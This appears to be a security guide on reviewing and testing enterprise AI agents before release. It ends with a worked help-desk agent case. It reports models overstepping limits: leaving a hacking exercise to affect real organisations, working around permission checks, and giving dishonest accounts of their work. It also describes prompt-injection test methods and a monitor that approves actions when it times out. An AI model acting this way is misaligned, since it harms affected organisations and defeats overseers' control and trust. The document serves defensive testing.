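| 6. Maker credentials | Yes | Block on maker credentials; safe sharing, once active | Yes | Secret scanner for personal keys |
| 7. Hard-coded credentials | None | None | In part, for ten formats | Secret scanner, with misses |
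| 8. Unneeded MCP tools | None | Data policy | Lists all MCP tools, needed or not | Tool list compared with the agent's record |
| 9. No instructions | None | None | Yes, but any text passes | Simple test for an empty string |
| 10. No active owner | None | None | Yes, for disabled accounts | Owner's name compared with the staff list |
| Role with too many permissions | None | Permissions boundary on AWS | None | Policy analyser, mainly for wildcards |
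| Tool that accepts any record number | None | None | None | Code review and a test with two accounts |
| Unneeded link to another agent | None | None | None ready-made, but the old inventory table listed connected agents | Diagram of which agent can call which |

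## Testing the agent's behaviour before release

An agent can pass every check of its settings and still do the wrong thing, because the model chooses its actions during each run. According to Help Net Security's *How AI agents are turning security inside-out*, two agents with identical configurations can produce very different outcomes, depending on their input data, prompt changes or the other agents they interact with.

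Results can also vary when the task stays the same. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise with Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off, so the figure doesn't predict how an office agent would behave. But it does show that one test proves little, because at that rate a tester who watched a single run would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

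### Production permissions, invented data

The tester needs a copy of the agent with the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions as the one that will go live. If the copy has fewer permissions, a database may refuse a request that it would accept in production, and the test will miss the fault. The data the copy can access should be invented, including suppliers, invoices, staff and salaries. The copy also needs its own credentials, and its emails should go to mailboxes that the tester controls.

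Before the first run, the tester should use the agent's account to try to reach an outside website and a production system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly sealed environment to the internet.

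The invented data should look real, since a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, where in 43% of transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A company testing its own agent can't correct for the effect either, but it can avoid obvious clues such as a supplier named "Test Supplier 1".

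Some of the invented records should contain a marker, a detail that exists nowhere else, such as a salary of £61,847.13 for a fictional employee. If that number appears in an answer, the agent must have got it from the marked record, because the model is very unlikely to guess it. Natanzi and Tang (2026) explain in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that leaks from stored documents, memories, logs and tool outputs need different remedies, so privacy tests have to cover the whole application. Testers can identify where a leak came from by putting a different marker in each of these places.

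| Location of the marker | What the tester learns if it appears in the wrong place |
|---|---|
| Another supplier's bank details | A lookup tool accepts any supplier's number |
| A payroll folder that the agent shouldn't reach | The agent's role covers too many folders |
| The agent's instructions | Users can extract the instructions |
| Another user's earlier conversation | The agent's memory isn't separate for each user |
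| A connected agent's knowledge file | A link between agents exposes the file |

A search for the markers can miss a leak, so the tester also has to check which records the agent opened. The model might, for example, round the salary to "about £62,000" or translate a marked sentence.

### The tests, in order

The tester starts the invoice agent on ordinary tasks, because they show what normal work looks like in the logs. A good set might have 30 invoices, including a credit note, a duplicate, a bill in a foreign currency and a bad scan. The agent should prepare the right drafts using only the tools and records it needs. If it opens the payroll folder to process an electricity bill, the tester has found a fault without having to simulate an attack.

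The next test uses requests that the user isn't entitled to make. Unlike the two-account test, it covers users who keep trying. A junior clerk might ask for a colleague's salary, rephrase the question, or say that the finance director has approved the request. The claim of approval is important to test because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. (Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards.) *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which researchers attacked agents to find their weaknesses, describes agents that obeyed people who weren't their owners and gave them access they weren't meant to have.

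Some actions are off limits whoever asks. The invoice agent mustn't renew a contract, even for the finance director. The tester takes these limits from the agent's record and tries to get the agent to break each one, repeating the test more often where only an instruction enforces the limit. The tests should also include permitted requests that sound similar, such as a question about when a contract expires, because otherwise an agent that refuses everything would pass. Anthropic tests its coding agent this way, with 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones, each run ten times. Without the extra safeguards of the live product, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones.

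The fourth group puts hostile text into every input the agent reads. For the invoice agent, these include the email's subject and body, attachments, file names, supplier records, error messages from tools and anything in its memory. Microsoft describes three attacks that can be adapted as tests: an email to an invoice mailbox with hidden instructions, a shared document that a malicious insider has edited, and a stranger's attempt to find out what a public chatbot can do. The planted text should contain an instruction whose result is easy to check, such as sending a marked record to the tester's outside mailbox. Natanzi and Tang note that attackers change the formatting, characters or language of a text to get it past filters, so the tester should do the same. If the platform allows it, the tester can run a second round with the filters off to see what the agent's own settings can prevent.

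Finally, the tester makes the tools fail. The accounting system might time out, refuse access, return an empty list or disappear from the agent's tool list. The agent should stop and report the problem, not invent a supplier number, create the same draft three times or look for a more powerful tool. Yang and colleagues found that agents were more likely to look for a more powerful tool after temporary errors. The checks around the agent can fail too. While monitoring its own staff's use, Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around broken permission checks to complete the user's task. If the agent uses supervised mode, the tester should therefore make the approval service unavailable and confirm that the agent takes no action until it returns.

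### Judging a run by more than the reply

An agent's reply is the weakest evidence of what it did. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, reports dishonesty rates in code summaries of 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures are from a test of coding work and don't carry over directly to invoices, but even the lower rate is too high for a tester to accept "I have saved the draft" as proof that the agent saved it.

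For each run, the tester compares the agent's reply with the tool log and with copies of the test data from before and after the run. The log shows which tools the agent called and with what inputs, and the copies show what changed. The connected system's own log is also useful because it may contain calls that the agent platform didn't record.

| Reply | Tool log | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
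| "I can't share salaries" | No payroll lookup | Unchanged | Pass |
| "I can't share salaries" | The agent read the payroll file | Unchanged | Fail: the agent has access it doesn't need |
| "I have saved the draft" | The accounting tool returned an error | No new draft | Fail: the user will think the work is done |
| "I have saved the draft" | Three calls to the accounting tool | Three identical drafts | Fail: someone could pay the supplier three times |
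| "Here is your summary" | The agent also sent an email | A marker is in the outside mailbox | Fail: data has left the company |

The second row matters even though the user saw nothing confidential. The model already had the salary in its input, and a differently worded question might have led it to reveal the figure.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose an agent has a fault that shows in 2% of runs. Each run then has a 98% chance of not showing it, so a team that tests the agent in 50 independent runs has about a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) of missing the fault. The team would need 149 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

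| Runs | Chance of missing a fault that shows in 10% of runs | 2% of runs | 0.5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 82% | 95% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 36% | 78% |
| 150 | Less than 0.1% | 5% | 47% |
| 300 | Less than 0.1% | 0.2% | 22% |

The same calculation works in reverse. If a team sees no failures in *n* runs, it can solve (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 to find the failure rate *p* at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance. For small rates, the answer is close to 3 divided by *n*, so 300 runs without a failure put the 95% upper bound near 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 runs are too few to show that. If the agent handles 10,000 invoices a year, a 1% rate would mean 100 wrong entries. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

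At two minutes each, 300 runs take ten hours of computer time, and a script can search the results for markers and unexpected changes. Few teams can do this for every request, so most runs should test for the worst action the agent could take. A single failure in those runs should stop the release. If the maker then changes the agent, the count restarts from zero because the earlier runs tested a different version.

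The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred repetitions of one question reveal little about how the agent handles other questions. Each run should start in a new conversation with the test data restored, and the requests should vary in subject and wording.

In Anthropic's browser tests, none of 1,100 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 with its strongest safeguards on. The attacks came from 110 scenarios with ten attempts each, so the upper bound on the success rate depends on whether those attempts were independent. If they all were, the bound would be about 0.3%. If attempts within a scenario always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 110 independent results, and the bound would be about 2.7%.

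### Why an attacker breaks the arithmetic

The 3-divided-by-*n* bound applies to requests like the ones in the test, but an adaptive attacker looks for requests that are different. If the agent refuses a hostile email, the attacker can reword it and try again, then keep using any version that works. The attacker needs only one success, so the agent's average failure rate matters little.

Gray Swan, a security firm, tested Fable 5.1 twice on the same 40 coding scenarios, with Anthropic's extra safeguards against injection turned off both times. In the first test, the firm trained an automated attacker on those scenarios, and 9.26% of its attempts succeeded. In the second, it trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and 56.87% succeeded. The increase came from the better attacker, so the first figure was not an upper limit on how often attacks could succeed.

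Repeated attempts also help attackers, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, when it controlled a computer through the screen without safeguards. A single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have reached 79% after only eight. Some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others, so testers learn more from trying ten different scenarios than from making ten times as many attempts at one.

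### Current resistance to prompt injection

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's system card of 1 September 2026 and describe Fable 5.1. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a newer version on 9 November. Each percentage is the share of attack attempts that succeeded, except the 15-attempt figure, which is the chance that at least one of the 15 succeeds.

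| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attacks | Without extra injection safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | Fixed set from public competitions | 0.1% at one attempt, 1.0% within 15 | Not reported |
| Screen control, 14 scenarios | Adaptive | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browser, 110 scenarios | Developed against an older model | 2.64% | 0% |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Adaptive, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
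| Coding, 40 scenarios | Adaptive, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |

On the Gray Swan benchmark, the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the benchmark, but Anthropic published this comparison and benefits from it. Benchmark scores also date quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5. The September card reports 4.8% for the same model, after Gray Swan added scenarios and attacks and Anthropic changed the test set-up.

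OpenAI uses its own tests, so its results aren't comparable with those from other tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks hidden in emails, web pages and other material succeeded 2.94% to 3.77% of the time across three versions of GPT-5.6. Direct attacks by a user on one of the versions, Sol, succeeded about 0.05% of the time. A company that tests its agent only by typing hostile requests into the chat window could miss the attacks that succeed more often. OpenAI has since released figures for a newer model, but a change note in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

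The model named in an agent's settings may not be the one that handles a hostile document. Anthropic's filters for dangerous cyber and biology requests can pass a request to an older model, and in the coding test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. Without the injection safeguards, every successful attack came through that older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The tester should find out whether the service can switch models and, if possible, record which one answered.

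Anthropic calls the stronger attacker's conditions highly permissive. The attacker trained on the exact test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target works and risks detection with every attempt. These differences are a fair reason not to expect 12.80% of real attacks to succeed, but a weaker one if the agent is public, so strangers can practise on it, or if the attacker is a company's own employee.

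For a permission that should never be misused, even the best figures are too high. A rate of 0.1% means one success in 1,000 attempts, and sending 1,000 emails costs almost nothing. With the safeguards on, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. If the invoice agent must never pay a new bank account, it shouldn't have a tool that can do so. If the task requires such a payment, the payment system should refuse it until a person has confirmed the account. A more resistant model is still worth choosing to reduce the risk of damage that these controls don't prevent, such as a misleading draft.

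### Whether run-time monitoring can replace the review

Reviewing an agent's settings in advance might seem like the wrong approach if its behaviour depends on what it reads each day. Help Net Security advises security teams to "shift from configuration reviews to behavioral monitoring" and argues that agents can gain new capabilities without anyone redeploying them. Microsoft makes a related case for its own product, Defender, arguing that a manipulated agent may do harm entirely within its permissions, which is hard to detect with traditional controls. Before a Copilot Studio agent uses a tool, topic or knowledge source, Defender can examine the planned action, its inputs and the results of earlier steps, and block the action.

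Monitoring can also find faults that are too rare to show up reliably in tests. Mythos 5.1 worked around permission checks or started other agents with the checks turned off in fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored. If a fault appeared in 0.01% of an agent's runs, 300 test runs would have only about a 3% chance of finding it. For a sales agent that has to email many different customers, a monitor can also check each address in context better than any fixed setting can.

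These are good reasons to monitor agents, but the review is still necessary. Help Net Security itself calls static checks "necessary but insufficient". If a monitor only raises alerts, it does so after the agent has acted. The company may be able to restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't take back a list of salaries that the agent has emailed to an outsider.

A monitor that blocks bad actions in advance can miss those that look normal. When the sales trainee asks an agent with maker credentials for a credit limit, the request contains no hostile text, and account managers ask the same question every day. The monitor would detect the fault only if it could check the trainee's rights in the database.

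The attacks in Microsoft's examples are easier to prevent than to detect. In one, a public chatbot without sign-in has customer information in its knowledge base, and Defender blocks someone who probes it for data. A reviewer would have removed the customer information before release. In the other two, the agent receives a hidden instruction to email confidential data to an attacker. Restricting who the agent can email would stop the data from being sent this way, whether or not Defender recognised the attack.

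Monitoring can also be misconfigured. In the preview of outside monitoring for Copilot Studio that Microsoft announced in September 2025, the agent treated an action as approved and continued if the monitoring system didn't respond within one second. Customers also couldn't choose which data went to the outside system, which received users' prompts and chat history. Microsoft may have changed these details, so the tester should check them on the live version. To check the timeout, the tester can delay the monitor's response in the test environment, ask the agent to send a harmless email that the monitor would normally block, and see whether it arrives.

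## A help-desk agent taken through the review

Microsoft's list of ten misconfigurations opens with a short scenario. Someone on a support team builds a help-desk agent with simple instructions and connects it to a company database (Dataverse, in another version of the post) through an MCP tool to look up customer information. They then turn off sign-in because the agent is "only" shared internally. Microsoft says the agent has more than half of the ten faults but doesn't say which.

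More than half means at least six. The description supports four, two of them directly and two by inference.

| Misconfiguration | Does the description support it? | What the reviewer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Broad sharing | In effect, since no sharing list applies without sign-in | Who is on the sharing list |
| 2. No sign-in | Yes | Nothing |
| 3. Risky web requests | No | Whether the agent makes any |
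| 4. Email tool with an open recipient | No | Whether it can send email, and to whom |
| 5. Dormant parts | No, the agent is new | Whether any test connections remain |
| 6. Maker credentials | Probably | Which account the database connection uses |
| 7. Hard-coded credentials | No | Whether anyone pasted in a key |
| 8. MCP tool | Yes, though having one isn't a fault in itself | Which of its functions are on |
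| 9. No instructions | No, it has simple ones | Whether they set any limits |
| 10. No active owner | No, the maker is still there | Who would take over from the maker |

The sign-in setting suggests that the agent uses its maker's credentials. Microsoft warns that tools that need the user's credentials stop working without sign-in, so a database tool that still works must have a stored connection. That connection could belong to an application, but a support worker who skipped sign-in probably used their own account. To reach six, Microsoft must be counting details that the description leaves out, or treating thin instructions and unused functions as faults.

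### The agent's record

The rest of this case uses an invented company and invented test results, but the settings and database functions are Microsoft's. The company has 4,000 employees, 35 of them in support. Its database has 12 tables, and the agent's task needs two of them, customers and support cases. The maker also looks after the database, so their account can read and change all 12 tables. The agent has an email tool with an open recipient field. Every morning at seven, a timer starts the agent, which emails the support team a list of overdue cases.

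| Entry | What the task needs | What the reviewer found |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer support staff's questions about customers and their cases, without changing any record or writing to customers | "Help with support questions" |
| Owner | The support manager | Nobody except the maker |
| Users | 35 support staff | Anyone with the link |
| Data | 2 tables | 12 tables |
| Tools | Reading the database, emailing the support mailbox | All the database functions, emailing any address |
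| Identities | Each user's own sign-in | The maker's account |
| Channels | Teams | Teams, the demo website and a morning timer |
| Worst action | Email a customer's details to the wrong colleague | Email all 12 tables to a stranger, which nobody could undo |

The agent gets a full review with hostile-text tests because it reads private data, takes in text from outsiders and can send email. It would take in outsiders' text even with sign-in on, since customers write much of the text in the support cases.

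The maker published the agent four days ago to try it out, so it is already exposed, and the reviewer first has an administrator quarantine it. It is harder to find out whether a stranger has used it because, according to Datadog Security Labs, conversations without sign-in don't generate the log event that normally records an agent's use. So the reviewer reads the stored transcripts and searches the database log for lookups at times when the maker wasn't working. The only such lookups come from the morning report, but this is weak evidence that no stranger used the agent, because a stranger's lookup during office hours would also appear under the maker's name.

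### The findings

A finding is rated critical if it could give customer data to an outsider, and high if it gives employees access they shouldn't have or lets the agent change records. It is medium if the harm depends on something else going wrong, and low if it only makes problems harder to deal with.

| No. | Finding | Evidence | Harm it allows | Severity | Fix | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
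| 1 | Sign-in is off | The settings page; a private browser window retrieved a marked record | Anyone with the link can read customer data | Critical | Select "Authenticate with Microsoft" and publish again | An outside account fails at every entrance |
| 2 | The maker shared the agent with everyone | The sharing list | With sign-in on, 3,965 people who don't need the agent could still use it | High | Share it with the support team's security group | A sales employee can't open it in Teams |
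| 3 | The database tool uses maker credentials | The tool's settings; the log shows the maker's name for a colleague's question | Every user gets the maker's access to 12 tables | High | Switch to end-user credentials | A support colleague can open a case but not a contract, and the log shows the colleague's name |
| 4 | All the database functions are on | The "Allow all" switch | A user or hostile text can change records and tables | High | Keep only two reading functions | A request to edit a dummy case changes nothing |
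| 5 | The model chooses the email recipient | The recipient setting; a test email reached an outside mailbox | Hostile text in a case can send customer data to an outsider | Critical | Fix the recipient as the support mailbox | Hostile text in dummy cases sends nothing outside |
| 6 | The morning report runs on the maker's account | The timer's connection | The report can read all 12 tables, and it stops if the maker leaves | Medium | Move the report out of the agent | One run uses its own account and reads only the case table |
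| 7 | The instructions set no limits | One sentence of text | The agent may drift from its task | Medium | Add the purpose, the limits and when to hand over to a person | Ordinary and off-limits requests, repeated |
| 8 | Only the maker answers for the agent | The record | Nobody is responsible if the maker leaves | Low | Make the support manager the owner | The manager accepts in writing |

Copilot Studio's scan would have warned the maker about the first three findings. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* describes a separate warning about the maker's credentials for agents that have a trigger. That warning should cover the sixth finding. The maker would have had no documented warning about the open recipient, one of the two critical findings.

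A default setting can cause this problem. The email tool is a workflow, and Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents* explains that each input of such a tool is set to "Dynamically fill with AI" unless the maker changes it. The maker can fix it by selecting "Custom value" and entering the support mailbox's address. The maker can also stop the model from selecting the tool by itself, so that the tool runs only when a scripted topic calls it.

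For the fourth finding, the reviewer counts the database tool's functions. Microsoft's *Dataverse MCP Server* lists 15. Five search, describe, read or download data. Two delete rows or tables, but only after "explicit user approval". The other eight create or change things, including records and whole tables, and the list mentions no approval for them. Requiring approval for deletions offers little protection while sign-in is off, because the user who approves may be a stranger.

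The number of functions can also grow. An older list in Microsoft's documentation has only 11, with none for transferring files. An agent with "Allow all" on would presumably have gained the new functions without anyone editing it. According to Microsoft's *Add tools and resources from a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server*, when a maker turns "Allow all" off, any functions added later stay off too. The help-desk agent's maker turns it off and leaves on only `read_query`, which runs searches, and `describe`, which shows how a table is laid out.

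Even those two functions could read all 12 tables when run with the maker's account. The MCP server has no table list of its own, and Microsoft says Dataverse's security roles determine which tables and records a user can reach. The other 34 support workers have a role that covers only the customer and case tables, so end-user credentials reduce the agent's access from 12 tables to two.

### The fix that breaks the morning report

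With end-user credentials, each support worker has to connect to the database, and the agent can no longer use its database tool on the demo website, where Microsoft doesn't support user credentials for tools. The team can accept both limitations. But the report of overdue cases will fail, because it runs at seven in the morning, when nobody is there to sign in.

The maker asks to keep the old setting because the team relies on the report. The reviewer refuses, because keeping it would give 34 people access to ten tables they have no right to see. There are three other options.

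One is a preview feature that lets triggers run on end-user credentials. Microsoft planned it for 30 July 2026, according to a notice reprinted by itelio. With it, the report could run on behalf of, say, the support manager, but it would still depend on one person's account.

It would be better to give the agent its own identity in Dataverse, with a role that covers only the case table. The log would then show the agent's name. But the reviewer doesn't want a daily report to depend on this feature yet, because it was also in preview in August, when Microsoft's *Secured and Governed your AI Agents* (2026) advised starting outside production.

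The third option is to produce the report without a language model, since "cases open for more than three days" is a fixed search. An ordinary automated flow can run that search and email the result to the support mailbox, using an application account that can read only the case table. Hostile text in a case can't redirect the flow, because no model interprets it.

The IT department needs ten working days to set up the account. Until then, a support worker will compile the list by hand, which takes about 20 minutes a day, or a little over three hours in total. The support manager accepts this. If the report had needed a model, for example to summarise angry messages, the reviewer would have suspended the report until the company could use the agent's own identity in production.

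The reviewer changes the credentials only for this agent's database tool, because Microsoft's environment-wide block on maker credentials would also have stopped other departments' scheduled agents.

### Retests and exposure

The maker corrects the agent and publishes it in a test environment with invented records. The outside account and the sales employee can't get in. A support colleague can open a case but not a contract, as intended.

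The maker can still get contracts through the agent because their own account covers all 12 tables, not because of a fault in the agent's settings. If the maker asked about a case containing hostile text, that text could cause the agent to misuse the maker's access. The company gives the maker a second account for database work and limits their everyday account to the support role.

The tester then plants instructions in dummy cases telling the agent to email the customer list to an outside mailbox. In four of 300 runs, the model follows them and calls the email tool. All four emails go to the support mailbox, because the model can no longer set the address. No data leaves the company in any of the runs, which alone would put the upper bound on the failure rate near 1%. The fixed address is better evidence than the count of runs without a leak, because it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.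 The four attempts are a good reason to keep the functions that change records turned off.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People who can reach the agent | Anyone with the link, including all 4,000 employees | 35 support staff |
| Tables it can read | 12 | 2 |
| Actions it can take unapproved | 14: 13 database functions and email to any address | 3: two reading functions and email to the support mailbox |

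The "before" count leaves out the two deletion functions because they need the user's approval. The remaining risks are smaller. The agent could still give a support worker a misleading answer, or send a customer's details to a mailbox that the whole team reads.

### The same agent in code

Suppose a developer writes the same agent in Python and runs it on Foundry, Microsoft's service for building and hosting coded agents. Four of the findings stay much the same. For example, the email function may still let the model fill in the recipient, and the agent still needs an owner. The other two appear in the sample code in Microsoft's *Connect agents to Model Context Protocol servers*. Microsoft recommends an `allowed_tools` list to limit which functions an agent can call, but the Python sample doesn't set one. Its instructions, "Use MCP tools as needed", set no limits either. The sample is only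 meant to show how to connect, but a developer in a hurry may leave both unchanged.

Another four findings change form:

| Finding | Copilot Studio version | Coded version |
|---|---|---|
| No sign-in | "No authentication" | A chat page or web address that accepts anonymous calls |
| Broad sharing | A sharing list with everyone on it | A sign-in check that accepts all 4,000 employees |
| Maker credentials | The maker's stored connection | The developer's personal token, or one broad service identity for every user |
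| Morning report | Fails with end-user credentials | A separate scheduled program with its own service identity |

A reviewer can easily miss the developer's token because it may be stored correctly. For one sample, Microsoft tells developers to save a personal GitHub token in a project connection, which keeps it out of the code. That token can read only public repositories, so sharing it does little harm. A developer who did the same with a token for the customer database would recreate the third finding. The help-desk agent should instead use Foundry's option to pass on the user's own identity. The morning report is easier to fix in Foundry than in Copilot Studio because the developer can give it a separate identity without waiting for a preview feature.

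Some problems appear only in the coded version. The agent's cloud role may give it access to storage or other services unrelated to support, and old keys may remain in the code's history. Microsoft's samples require approval for every MCP call, which is stricter than the Copilot Studio agent's settings, but the developer has to write the approval screen and its rules.

The Python sample shows the approver the function's name and inputs, while the C# and TypeScript samples show only the server and the function. Microsoft advises on the same page to review the inputs before approving, so the reviewer should run the approval screen once and check that they appear.

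### The decision

The reviewer refuses the version that the maker submitted and recommends releasing the corrected one with limits. The limits are needed because the model followed planted instructions in four runs and the account for the morning report doesn't exist yet. Refusing the corrected version too would deny 35 people a useful tool because of risks that the new settings largely contain.

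Customer data is sensitive, so the approvers also note that they are departing from the six cyber agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They give the fixed email recipient and each user's own database access as the controls that make this acceptable. One sentence records the decision:

On 4 December 2026, the support manager, the database owner and the security reviewer approve version 7 of the help-desk agent for use by the 35 support staff in Teams until 4 June 2027. The agent may read the customer and case tables under each user's own sign-in and may send email only to the support mailbox. The approval does not include the morning report.

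Besides the usual triggers, such as a new model or a departed owner, the approvers list four changes that would reopen this decision:

- **A new channel.** Adding one that doesn't support user credentials for tools, such as the demo website, could tempt the maker to restore their own.
- **A wider support role.** If an administrator lets support staff read the contracts table, the agent can read it too, although nobody has edited the agent. The database owner therefore has to tell the support manager about any change to that role.
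- **A different MCP server.** The descriptions of a server's functions can carry hostile text. Microsoft (2026) describes this technique as appearing this year against a growing range of enterprise agents.
- **Permission to change records.** The team will probably ask for this first, because closing a case by hand is tedious.

If the team does ask, the agent will need supervised mode for that function. In September, Microsoft's roadmap listed a switch that makes an agent wait for a person's approval before it runs a chosen tool, regardless of the agent's instructions. The switch was still in development but due for release that month, so the reviewer would first have to confirm that it works. The approver will be able to allow a single call or every call in the session. Support staff should approve each closure separately, because a session-wide approval given for one case would also allow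 a change prompted by hostile text in the next.
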